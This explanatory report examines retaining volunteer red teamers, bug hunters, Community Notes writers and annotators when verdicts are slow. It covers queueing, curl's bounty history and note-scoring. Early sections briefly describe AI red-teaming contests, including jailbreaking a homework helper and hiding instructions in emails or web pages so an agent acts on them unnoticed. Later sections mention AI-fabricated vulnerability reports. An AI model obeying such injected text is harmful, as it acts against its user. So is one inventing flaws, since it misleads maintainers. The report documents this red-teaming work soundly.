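# Keeping volunteer red teamers and crowd evaluators when feedback on their work is slow

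## What do these contributors do, and what are they waiting to hear?

Companies and public bodies that run software, AI models and online platforms leave part of the search for faults to outsiders. Independent hackers look for security holes in the hope of a payment. Contest entrants try to make AI models misbehave, social media users write and rate corrections to misleading posts, and pools of people label the examples that developers use to train and test AI models. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice in software to Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, in 1995. According to *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Twitter, now X, began a pilot of user-written corrections in January 2021, and YouTube, Meta and TikTok have since launched their own systems.

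Contributors are people outside the organising body, paid or unpaid, who submit red teaming or evaluation work. They usually hand in their work first and later receive a verdict on whether it was any good. The verdict can arrive within seconds or after weeks, and some contributors never get one. Organisers would like to know whether the wait drives people away, and what those who stay learn to aim for in the meantime.

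### Four kinds of work

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money or credit for reports of security flaws. Suppose a hunter notices that changing one digit in a shop's web address brings up another customer's invoice. She sends the shop the steps to reproduce the fault, often through a marketplace such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The report then goes through triage, the first human assessment of whether it is real, new and serious. According to the software company GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, HackerOne's staff first work with the hunter to validate the report, then assign it to GitLab's own team, which usually trusts their judgement but sometimes checks again.

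Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures. The AI security company Gray Swan runs public red-teaming contests, including one for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in March and April 2025. One task in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* was to talk an AI homework helper into finishing a student's entire assignment, then submit the conversation as a "break".

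Entrants in such a contest do most of their work before they submit anything for judging. In a later Gray Swan contest, they hid instructions in emails, files or web pages that an AI agent would read, and tried to make the agent act on them without the user noticing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people. Entrants submitted about a quarter of these (67,634) for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. Between submissions, they watched how the agent responded and adjusted the attack. Gray Swan still uses this format, and relaunched its arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

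Community Notes is X's system for attaching short corrections to posts. For example, if a post shows a flooded street and gives yesterday's date, a contributor might write two lines saying the photograph is nine years old and link to the original. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful or not, and X displays it only if enough of them, from different points of view, find it helpful. Rating is both a task in itself and the way contributors earn the right to write notes. According to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, the company first required newcomers to make valuable ratings before they could write, then extended the rule to everybody. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been writing notes, but contributors' ratings still determine which ones appear.

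The last kind of work is the most routine. An annotator in a pool reads two chatbot answers to the same question and votes for the better one, or reads a comment and marks whether it contains a threat. The organiser may mix in a few known-answer items, whose correct answers it already has, to check that annotators are paying attention. It needs annotators because the other items have no answer key.

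The boundaries between these jobs are loose. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. The people involved ranged from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, to licensed professionals and security practitioners. An engagement could last thirty minutes or two weeks.

### Volunteers and people working on spec

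Only the writers and raters of Community Notes are strictly volunteers, since X does not pay them. Bug hunters and contest entrants work for a reward they may not get. If two hunters find the same security flaw, normally only one is paid. In a survey of 159 hunters by Akgul and colleagues, 33 said they earned less than $999 a year from bounties, and 12 said they earned $75,000 or more. Most spent under twenty hours a week on bounties. A few of the hunters they interviewed were content with reputation alone, and one reported bugs whether or not anybody paid.

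Contest entrants can know at once that an attack worked without knowing how much it will earn. For part of its 2025 challenge, Gray Swan divided a fixed $15,000 among all the successful breaks in a period, so each would earn $5 if entrants produced 3,000 and less if they produced more. If an entrant's winnings came to less than $100, Gray Swan carried the balance over to future competitions instead of paying it out.

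Annotators more often earn a set rate, and their work is the closest to ordinary employment. This report groups them with the others because they all put in effort before they know whether it counts, and any of them can stop contributing without notice. The wait affects them differently, though. A bug hunter with an unanswered report may be short of rent money, while someone whose note is unrated just doesn't know how it did, so a remedy that keeps one of them working may do nothing for the other.

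### Four stages of feedback

"Feedback" covers several separate events. HackerOne times four of them for each bug report: first response, triage, bounty and resolution, all of which appear in HackerOne's *Response Efficiency Dashboard*. With slightly broader names the same division fits the other kinds of work:

- **Acknowledgement**: the organiser has received the contribution.
- **Validity**: the contribution is, or is not, real, correct or useful. This is the verdict proper.
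- **Decision**: the organiser pays, publishes or rejects.
- **Consequence**: something changes in the world. An engineer fixes the flaw, a developer retrains the model, or a reader learns that the photograph is old.

Anything a contributor gets before the verdict, such as points, an automatic check or a thank-you message, is an early signal.

The validity of a contribution is often separate from the decision about what to do with it. For example, the second bug hunter to report a flaw is right but goes unpaid. On Community Notes, however, the status that marks a note as helpful also publishes it.

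| Work | Acknowledgement | Validity | Decision | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report | Target 1 business day, limit 5 | Target 2 business days, limit 10 | Target 1 business day after triage | Target 30 business days for a fix |
| Attack in an AI contest | Immediate | Immediate from an automatic judge; human appeals sometimes only after the close | Prizes after a wave or the whole contest, sometimes weeks later | AI developers receive the attacks; entrants see overall results a month or more later |
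| Writing a Community Note | On submission | Arrives with the decision | Hours in a quick case; for most notes, never | Readers see the note; its effect on them is visible only in aggregate studies |
| Rating a Community Note | On submission | Indirect, through a score for valuable ratings; no fixed time | The right to write notes, once the score is high enough | As for the note |
| Label or preference vote | On submission | Immediate for a known-answer item; possibly never for a real one | Payment, on the project's own schedule | A retrained or tested model, with no visible link to one person's vote |

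The figures for bug reports are recommendations from an older HackerOne post, *Healthy programs make for happy hackers. Introducing response SLAs*, and real programs can miss them badly. HackerOne's newer *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* sets baseline triage targets of three business days for a critical flaw, five for a serious one and ten for the rest. The count starts only once the company has enough information to reproduce the problem, so a hunter who first has to answer two rounds of questions will count more days than the company does.

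Contests give participants quick initial feedback, but final decisions can take weeks or months. In Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* contest, held at the hacker conference of that name, an automatic grader accepted or rejected each attack immediately, while staff and invited experts considered appeals only after the event. The UK AISI contest closed on 6 April 2025, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* dates the results to 9 May. Microsoft ran a contest in which teams attacked an AI email assistant. *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, published in December 2024, promised a live scoreboard throughout, and *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* named the winners in March 2025.

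Contributors learn least about the last column. After the contest with the hidden instructions, AI developers received the attacks on their own models to help them train defences, according to Dziemian (2026) in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is also receiving data, which it plans to use to improve its own security measurements, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. An entrant who reads these accounts still can't tell whether her own attack led anyone to change anything.

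### Late, missing, ambiguous, negative

People who complain about feedback may mean any of four things, and studies often run them together.

Feedback is late if it arrives after the contributor needed it or after the organiser had promised it, and missing if it never arrives. A contributor who has waited twenty days cannot tell whether the answer will come the next day or never. Only someone with the complete records can tell late from missing feedback afterwards. Where nobody has set a deadline, as on Community Notes, "late" has no clear meaning.

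Ambiguous feedback is a response that leaves the contributor unable to tell how the work went. The best example is the Community Notes status "Needs More Ratings". *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that 87.1% of notes written since January 2024 had this status, while 9.4% were "helpful" and the rest "not helpful". A note needs about ten ratings before it has a realistic chance of publication. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, found that 54% of the undecided notes had fewer than that. The same label therefore covers notes that hardly anyone looked at and notes that many people looked at without agreeing. A writer would want to respond to the first by choosing a more visible post and to the second by writing a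 better note.

A verdict can also change. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that reached "helpful" about three hours after its author proposed it. The account it corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote it down, and after about a day the note was back at "Needs More Ratings". In contests, an appeal can turn a rejection into a success.

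Negative feedback also counts as feedback, and a hunter who hears within a day that her report is worthless may well quit even though the answer came quickly. A study that compares people whose work the organiser accepted with people whose work it rejected therefore measures the effect of the answer, not the wait. Rejections can also be ambiguous. Under the rules of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, the judges' decision is final and "no correspondence will be entered into", so an entrant cannot ask what was wrong.

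The survey by Akgul and colleagues shows how the categories overlap in practice. One of the challenges it asked hunters to rate, "lack of responses or slow responses", combines missing and late feedback. Two others were a reward lower than expected, for instance because the company had downgraded the flaw's severity, and having too many reports marked as duplicates. Those two are disappointing answers, and they would hurt just as much if they came quickly.

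### Counting who stays

Retention is the share of contributors who contribute again within a stated period, and attrition is the share who do not. The stated period matters more than it looks. For Community Notes, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues use three measures:

1. *Monthly active authors*: everyone who wrote at least one note that month, helpful or not.
2. *Yearly persistence*: of the people who wrote their first note in a given half-year, the share still writing one year later, or two.
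3. *A second note within four months*: of all first-time authors, the share who wrote again in that window.

Monthly active authors is a head count and does not by itself measure retention. Forty thousand authors in January and forty thousand in June could be the same people or entirely different ones. The other two measures follow individuals but can disagree about the same person. Someone who writes two notes in one week and then stops counts as retained on the four-month measure but lost on the yearly one, while the reverse may be true of someone who writes every autumn. The four-month measure is fairer to recent joiners, who have not yet had a year in which to return. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites another figure for the same community, the share of authors still active six months after their first note. These percentages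 measure different things and should not be compared directly. They also cover only writing, so a person who stops writing notes but still rates them every day counts as having left.

Suppose retention does fall. Discouragement is one explanation, and there are duller ones.

The mix of new authors may have changed, which would affect retention. X opened Community Notes to many new countries in 2023 and to the whole world by the second half of 2024. If 60% of authors in the original countries write a second note and 30% of authors in the new ones do, overall retention falls from 60% to 45% once the new countries supply half of each cohort, even though neither group has become less likely to continue. Stricter entry requirements can raise retention without making anyone keener, since people who had to earn the right to write are likely to be the persistent ones. The number of notes can also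 rise while human authors leave, because AI writers add to it. X's own AI writer, which runs on a handful of accounts, produced 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues.

Some people leave because they have done what they came to do. Microsoft ran its contest partly to give people a safe place to try this kind of attack, so a person who tried it for a weekend and moved on got what Microsoft was offering. Gray Swan gave $100 to each of the first fifty newcomers to score a break, which will have attracted people with no plans to return. Bug hunters also listed boredom and lack of time among their challenges, and prompt replies would not solve either problem.

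Retention in a contest falls to zero when the contest ends, as it had for the UK AISI challenge by 7 April 2025. It is more sensible to measure whether people who entered one weekly wave came back for the next, or whether they took part in the organiser's next event, though its prizes, models and tasks may all be different.

Surveys avoid the counting problem by asking people directly, but they mostly reach those who are still active. Akgul and colleagues messaged 586 hunters who had a public bug report from the first half of 2020. This was a sensible way to find experienced people, but it was poorly suited to finding those who had given up years before. The survey also began with a separate question about reasons for leaving a program, but the answers overlapped so much with the general challenges of bug hunting that the researchers merged the two lists. A hunter who finds slow replies maddening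 but has never quit over them can therefore still rate them highly on the merged list.

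## Why does the verdict come late?

Somebody has to read every report, and reading one usually takes far more work than sending one. AI tools have widened the gap. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the free data-transfer program curl, described the problem as "easy to generate, hard to process" in his talk about curl, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). He quoted an example from Contrast Security, a security company, in which an AI scan of a large business application produced 3,560 findings for $315 in fees, or about nine cents each. Checking them all, at half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, would cost $128,000, or about $36 each.

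Half an hour may be too low. Google's Chrome team put triage at 5 to 30 or more minutes per report, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026), but triage is only the first step. In *The pressure*, Stenberg lists what he does with a curl report: verify the claim, judge how much it matters, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory, and discuss it all with the bug hunter and his own team. He puts the assessment at hours to days per report, with good reports taking longer than bad ones.

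The people doing this work are often volunteers too. No company or foundation owns curl. Customers who buy support contracts pay for a few maintainers, including Stenberg, to work on it full time, and he also spends his evenings on it. In May 2026 he wrote that his wife had, for the first time, voiced concern about his hours.

Maintainers can't ignore the pile of reports, because a real flaw endangers users whoever or whatever found it, as Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026). The bureaucracy around confirmed flaws is another reason. Each one gets a number, called a CVE, in a public catalogue that security teams everywhere follow. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that if curl refused a CVE to a real but trivial flaw, the hunter could appeal and somebody else would issue it.

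### A simple queue

Queueing theory has a standard model for this. Suppose reports arrive at random, λ a week on average, and the team can check μ a week on average. The mean time from submission to verdict, W, is then

W = 1/(μ − λ)

When a new report arrives, L others are in the system on average. The team needs 1/μ weeks for each report, including the new one, so the average stay is W = (L + 1)/μ. By Little's law, the average number of reports in the system equals the arrival rate times the average stay, so L = λW. Substituting this into the first equation gives W = 1/(μ − λ).

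Take a team that can check eight reports a week:

| Arrivals per week | Mean time to a verdict | Reports in the system, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.75 days | 1 |
| 7 | 1 week | 7 |
| 7.8 | 5 weeks | 39 |
| More than 8 | No average; the backlog keeps growing | No average |

If a team can review eight submissions a week, an increase from 7 to 7.8 submissions a week adds 11% to its work and makes the average wait five times as long. The team can't save unused hours for a busy week, and when it is nearly always busy, it has very little spare time to clear the backlog after a burst. Once submissions arrive faster than the team can review them, the wait keeps growing and has no stable average. At ten a week, the backlog grows by two every week, so someone who submits after half a year joins a queue of more than fifty.

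When arrivals are close to capacity, small changes can also shorten the wait a lot. With 7.8 reports arriving a week, raising capacity from eight to nine cuts the mean wait from five weeks to under six days. Keeping out 0.8 reports a week instead cuts it to one week. Overloaded organisers try to limit submissions probably because this is usually quicker than finding another experienced checker.

Waiting times also vary widely around the mean. At seven arrivals a week, about one report in twenty takes more than three weeks. Waiting times in this model are also memoryless, so a hunter who has already waited a week and knows nothing about the queue should still expect to wait another week on average.

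All this assumes that reports arrive independently at a fixed average rate, and that checking times follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones. It also assumes that the team works like a single checker taking reports in order, that nobody withdraws, and that the queue has run long enough for the averages to settle. Real queues break most of these assumptions. Reports come in batches, teams take serious flaws first, and tired checkers slow down or leave, so capacity falls just when it is needed. These differences mostly lengthen the wait, at least for minor reports, though a maintainer can shorten it by throwing out some fakes in a minute.

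Community Notes fit the model badly. Raters choose which notes to rate instead of taking them in a set order, so a note that nobody picks can wait forever even when the raters as a group have time to spare.

### What happened at curl

curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. From April 2019 it offered bounties through HackerOne, with money from a fund called the Internet Bug Bounty. By the end the program had paid out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

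In 2025, people who reported bugs to curl got a first answer quickly but waited longer for their money. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, counted three to four reports a week and seven experienced maintainers to handle them. On average somebody replied within an hour, and the assessment then took from a few hours to several days. A hunter could claim the bounty only after curl had closed and published her report, usually on the day of a release, and releases came every eight weeks.

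The quality of the reports dropped. In earlier years the confirmed rate, the share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities, had been above 15%, so the team read fewer than seven reports for each real flaw. From the start of 2025 it fell below 5%, or more than twenty reports per flaw. Many were AI-written fabrications. In his slides, Stenberg debunks one about a crash that never happened in a function that did not exist. He wrote that debunking such reports could take a long time and took "a serious mental toll".

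The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg hoped that without a reward people would have no reason to send in made-up flaws. At the same time, curl left HackerOne and asked hunters to use the private reporting form on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Submissions dropped substantially, but the form didn't let the team publish rejected reports or write notes that the hunter wouldn't see. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without offering a reward.

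Then people started sending reports again, and the reports were good. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by April they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the share confirmed had recovered to 15–16%. Almost all of them involved AI. By late May the team was getting more than one a day, and halfway through a release cycle it already had twelve confirmed flaws waiting for publication, a record for the project.

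The maintainers responded by announcing in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that they would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, except from customers with support contracts. They also moved the next release back two weeks to leave time for the backlog. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg describes almost immediate relief. People went back to reviewing features and fixing documentation, and no emergency came up. One bug hunter emailed his private address anyway, and he ignored the message. He expected a flood of reports on reopening, but in his weekly email of 14 August 2026, *Daniel's week*, he called their frequency "rather low".

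The lull ended in October, when about ten new reports a day arrived over a weekend and the days after it. Stenberg spent most of that week sorting them, he wrote in *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026. He also wrote that Daniel Gustafsson, one of the seven, had stepped down from the security team. The team had also begun to stop triage for a few days before each release so that it could finish the release. It did this in early September, in October, and most recently in the first week of December, when it put off 25 new findings until after the release. A hunter who reports shortly before a release therefore waits longer, regardless of what is in her report.

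### Minor flaws in public

Since 26 October 2026, bug hunters have reported low and medium severity vulnerabilities in curl through the project's public issue tracker on GitHub. Only high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. The change covers nearly all submissions, because in recent years the team could quickly rate over 90% of them below "high".

Stenberg (2026) explains the assessment labels in *Scrutinize our assessments*. A maintainer first marks a possible vulnerability `vuln:ASSESS`. After the assessment, the team replaces this with `vuln:LOW` or `vuln:MEDIUM` for a confirmed vulnerability, or `vuln:NONE` for a report that is at most an ordinary bug. Anyone can comment while a report is under assessment, and anyone with a good argument can ask the team to reconsider a label.

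The `vuln:ASSESS` label shows a hunter early on that a maintainer has seen her report. She can also look up how many other reports are waiting and what happened to similar ones. On HackerOne, she could see only her own report until the team had finished with it. But the label doesn't indicate what the verdict will be or set a deadline for it.

Stenberg hoped the new procedure would spread the work among more people, though he did not expect it to reduce the work per report. It puts users at some risk, because attackers can now read about a minor flaw before the fix has shipped. He accepted that risk for minor flaws but kept serious ones private to avoid it.

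The first large test came on 5 November, when Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg posted them one by one over several days to lessen the impact. By 18 November the team had reached an initial verdict on all of them. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw that the report warned about.

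In *Daniel's week* for 21 November 2026, Stenberg reported that curl had merged code from over 200 people that year, more than in any earlier year. He thought the growing number of public issues had given newcomers places to start. He also thought AI tools had helped many of them, so the increase can't all be credited to the policy. He now spends more of his week reviewing newcomers' contributions. In October, the project limited each contributor to two open code submissions at once.

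### Did removing the money work?

After curl stopped paying bounties, its confirmed rate tripled within three months. The details don't support the simple conclusion that bounties attract rubbish.

| Period | Reward | Where hunters reported | Volume | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 3–4 a week in September | Under 5% |
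| February 2026 | No | GitHub, private form | Substantially lower | Not given |
| March–April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Mid-October 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 10 a day at the peak | Not given |
| November 2026 | No | GitHub in public for minor flaws | 45 from Anthropic's scanner; 8 others in one quieter week | 5 of the 45; none of the 8 |

The reward and the platform changed together at the end of January, so either could explain the quiet February. Stenberg wondered whether the people sending junk hadn't found the new address yet. In March, curl returned to HackerOne but kept the reward change, which would have been a decent test if nothing else had been going on. Volume quickly rose above its old level. Taken alone, that would suggest that the platform change caused the February dip.

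But AI tools were getting much better in the same months. Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other open-source projects were seeing more and better reports, and more than two dozen said they were, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. He called the poll unscientific, and projects with nothing to report had little reason to answer. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* gives a firmer count, from the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026, 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The rise began in April, though these organisations did not all drop their bounties in the spring.

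In 2025, curl received 3.5 reports a week and confirmed 5% of them, or about one real vulnerability every six weeks. In the spring, it received seven a week and confirmed 15.5%, or about one a week. Withdrawing a reward might discourage people from sending junk, but it is hard to see how it would help them find six times as many real flaws, as better tools would. The number of reports that were not vulnerabilities also rose, from roughly three a week to six, although a much larger share of them now described genuine bugs.

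The disappearance of made-up reports is harder to explain. Perhaps people stopped inventing flaws once there was nothing to gain, or newer models stopped inventing flaws for them. Both would have happened at about the same time, and curl couldn't tell them apart from the reports it received. HackerOne's figures from before the change show that a reward alone does not cause a flood of reports. Over the four quarters in which curl's reports rose sharply, the number of reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly.

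By November curl had decided to raise the threshold for its lowest severity level, so some reports it now labels as ordinary bugs would have counted as vulnerabilities in April. The 11% confirmed rate for Anthropic's findings therefore can't be compared directly with the 15–16%.

So we cannot separate the effects of the money, the platform and the tools. The case does show that a famous project could stop paying and still receive more real vulnerabilities than before, at a time when AI had made them easy to find. Stenberg counts reports rather than returning hunters, so his figures don't show how many of the same people kept sending them. The section on thanks, credit and money covers other evidence about pay.

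### Google and Apple limit the intake

Large companies with far more staff have had the same problem. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities (flaws in the software itself) through its reward program for its open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It still handles reports it received before that date and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

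Before the pause, Google had tried milder measures in March, demanding stronger proof for some reports and dropping rewards for certain flaws in less important projects, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Evidently these measures did not hold down the number of reports enough.

In October, Google was still paying for reports and still complaining of invalid ones, while curl had stopped paying and said its made-up reports were practically gone. This difference may not show that money attracts junk, because the two may be counting invalid reports differently. Google's complaints in March included reports of real coding mistakes in places where they could do little harm. curl would call these ordinary bugs, and about 85% of its own submissions in the spring were not vulnerabilities either.

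Apple took a narrower approach in June 2026, limiting the number of new reports a researcher can have open at once and adding a 30-day cool-off period. It confirmed the change to the *Financial Times* in August, citing the growing volume of AI-generated submissions, and said researchers "can easily request an increase", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Apple's published rules also say it may stop processing a person's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly submit theoretical problems or unvalidated AI findings.

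A cap on open reports applies equally to careful and careless bug hunters until somebody grants an exception. Bynario, a seven-person start-up, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks, including an exploit that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. It had sent Apple five reports in 2026 when it hit the limit, and it could not submit the exploit, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Apple contacted Bynario after the *Financial Times* took an interest, but most people with a blocked report don't have access to that kind of press attention.

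Limits like these shorten the queue partly by making contributors wait before they can submit. A hunter who found a curl flaw on 1 July had to wait 33 days to submit it, and a response time measured from submission would not include those days. She also risked losing credit to someone else who found the same flaw and submitted it first. Organisers who publish faster response times after introducing a cap or a pause may therefore have made some contributors wait longer.

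The alternative is to increase triage capacity. The Chrome team, which by March 2026 had received more reports than in all of 2025, has been moving triage to a mix of fixed rules and AI. Volunteer projects can use AI tools too, as curl does to review code, but their maintainers still have to decide whether a strange behaviour matters to anybody. Stenberg thinks AI tools and human bug hunters are both poor at distinguishing ordinary bugs from vulnerabilities.

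### Delays that more checkers would not remove

Even if curl hired ten more experienced people and bug hunters got their verdicts within a day, they would still wait for much of what follows the verdict.

Part of that wait is the embargo, when everybody involved keeps a flaw secret so that attackers can't use it before there is a fix. During this time the hunter knows she was right but can't show anyone. On 7 October 2026 Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the next release would fix a high-severity flaw, and he withheld all details until the release a week later. Under curl's policy, the team may add the fix for such a flaw to the public code no more than 48 hours before release, because anybody can read the code and work out what the flaw is. The team warns the makers of open-source operating systems at most seven days ahead.

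The release schedule adds a longer wait. With a release every eight weeks, a flaw confirmed at a random moment waits four weeks on average for publication. The team can release early when it has to, as it did after six weeks because of the serious flaw in October. But an early release creates extra work, and adding people to triage would not shorten the schedule. Even a finished fix may be slow to reach users. At Chrome, a repair typically takes weeks to get from the public code to the version most people use, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*.

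Programs often wait for all this before they pay, but they don't have to. Apple resolves most reports within 90 days and normally decides on the reward afterwards, so that it can judge the whole problem. It makes an exception for bug hunters who capture a "target flag", a marker planted in the system that they can reach only by breaking in. Once an engineer has confirmed such a report, Apple processes the award before the fix is released. The hunter must still keep quiet about the problem until then.

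For attacks on AI models, the slow part is training. A developer can sometimes block a trick with a filter around the model, but making the model itself more resistant means adding the attack to a collection of examples, training on it, and checking that the new version still refuses harmful requests and helps with legitimate ones. The improvement reaches users when the developer releases the next model. By then, thousands of other examples have gone into the same training run, and even the developer may be unable to tell a red teamer what her attack contributed.

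## Do Community Notes writers leave when their notes are not shown?

X uses a formula instead of a triage team to decide which Community Notes to show. Every hour, it runs the formula on contributors' ratings, and a note appears publicly under a post only if it scores high enough, which most notes never do. X also releases the data, with codes in place of names, so researchers can check whether people stop writing notes when theirs stay hidden.

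### How X decides which notes to show

A contributor can rate a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which X records as 1, 0.5 or 0. X then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all these ratings, on the assumption that each rating is a sum of four parts:

rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The formula predicts a rating from an overall mean that is the same for everybody, the rater's leniency, the note's helpfulness, and the product of the rater's and note's viewpoints. A rater who calls nearly everything helpful has high leniency. A viewpoint is a positive or negative number that X calculates from who has agreed with whom in the past, without asking anyone about politics. When the rater's and note's viewpoints have the same sign, the formula predicts a higher rating. The note's helpfulness is the approval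 that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, a note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5 to be shown, and must also meet a few minimum counts.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters have a leniency of zero, and every rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Nine people with viewpoint +1 rate a note helpful, and one person with viewpoint −1 rates it not helpful. In a simple vote the note would win with 90%. The formula gives two equations:

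- 0.2 + helpfulness + note's viewpoint = 1
- 0.2 + helpfulness − note's viewpoint = 0

Solving the equations gives the note a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5, so X does not show it. Twenty more supporters from the same side would not change this, because the first equation already accounts for them.

If four of the five raters on each side rate a note helpful, its approval is lower, at 80%. But both sides give it the same average rating, so its viewpoint is zero and its helpfulness is 0.6.

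Ten ratings are still too few for this second note. X pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, and Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as starting each note with about nine extra ratings of no helpfulness. After k real ratings, the second note scores 0.6 × k/(k + 9), or 0.32 after ten ratings and 0.41 after twenty. A note that everyone on both sides liked would pass after nine ratings, close to the ten that X's team gives as the practical minimum.

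The adjustment stops a handful of friendly raters from getting a note published, but it also leaves many good notes waiting. Laprevotte found 529,847 undecided notes that met every condition except the helpfulness score. About a third of them had ratings that were good enough but too few. Of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 69% had received no more ratings from established raters after the first three days. Most of these writers effectively had nothing left to wait for after that, although their notes were still marked "Needs More Ratings". Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that can publish some notes on fewer ratings.

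Other notes stay undecided because their early ratings split sharply along political lines. X holds these notes back even when most raters approve of them, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* from the think tank R Street Institute. X doesn't count this as a rejection, since raters from the other side could still approve of them.

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes influencers' claims that vote counting in the Los Angeles mayoral election was rigged against the candidate Spencer Pratt. They pointed to changing figures on the Associated Press website. The Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement officials all disputed the claim. People and AI programs proposed notes, including accurate and well-sourced ones, but none passed.

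Writers who get a verdict usually get it quickly. R Street examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found a median wait of 6.3 hours for human-written notes that reached a verdict. About three quarters of verdicts, on human and AI notes together, came within 15 hours, and a tenth took longer than 45. But 79.5% of the human notes were still at "Needs More Ratings", and another 7.4% were too new to have a status. Laprevotte's average delay is longer, at 26 hours, because it is measured from the original post instead of the note and because a few very slow cases raise the average.

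Meta's notes system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads is based on X's, and Meta has reported publishing 6% of proposed notes, according to Laprevotte. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. Low publication rates are therefore not unique to X, but neither figure shows whether Meta's writers come back.

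### Who writes, and who comes back

By autumn 2025, almost 1.3 million people had enrolled in Community Notes and more than 280,000 had written at least one note, according to Indicator, the news site where Mantzarlis summarised his paper with Arjmandi-Lari and Stafford. In a typical month of 2024, between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote a note. Indicator later reported that the number of monthly authors fell 8.4% during 2025.

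In 2024, the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes, and the top 7.5% wrote half. X could therefore lose more published notes if a few dozen of these authors left than if thousands of people who write only once did.

X gives its best writers an advantage. A "top writer" must have at least ten more helpful notes than unhelpful ones, and the difference must be at least 4% of all the notes they have written. Miller and colleagues report that only 3.5% of the human writers active in June 2026 qualified. Top writers can see which posts other users want a note on, and X gives their notes priority when it notifies raters. Their notes therefore get more raters, which makes further success more likely. If successful writers stay longer, it may be because they liked having their notes published or because X gave their later notes a better chance.

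Newcomers have become less likely to stay. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that the share of authors who remain from one year to the next has fallen since 2023. The figures in Indicator's summary point the same way:

| When they wrote their first note | What counts as staying | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | Still active after six months | 63% |
| Second half of 2024 | Still active after six months | 44% |
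| January 2024 | A second note within four months | 67% |
| February 2025 | A second note within four months | 54% |

Of the people who started in the first half of 2023, 29% were still active two years later.

X's expansion into new countries may explain some of the decline. Everybody on X is now eligible, which should make later groups easier to compare.

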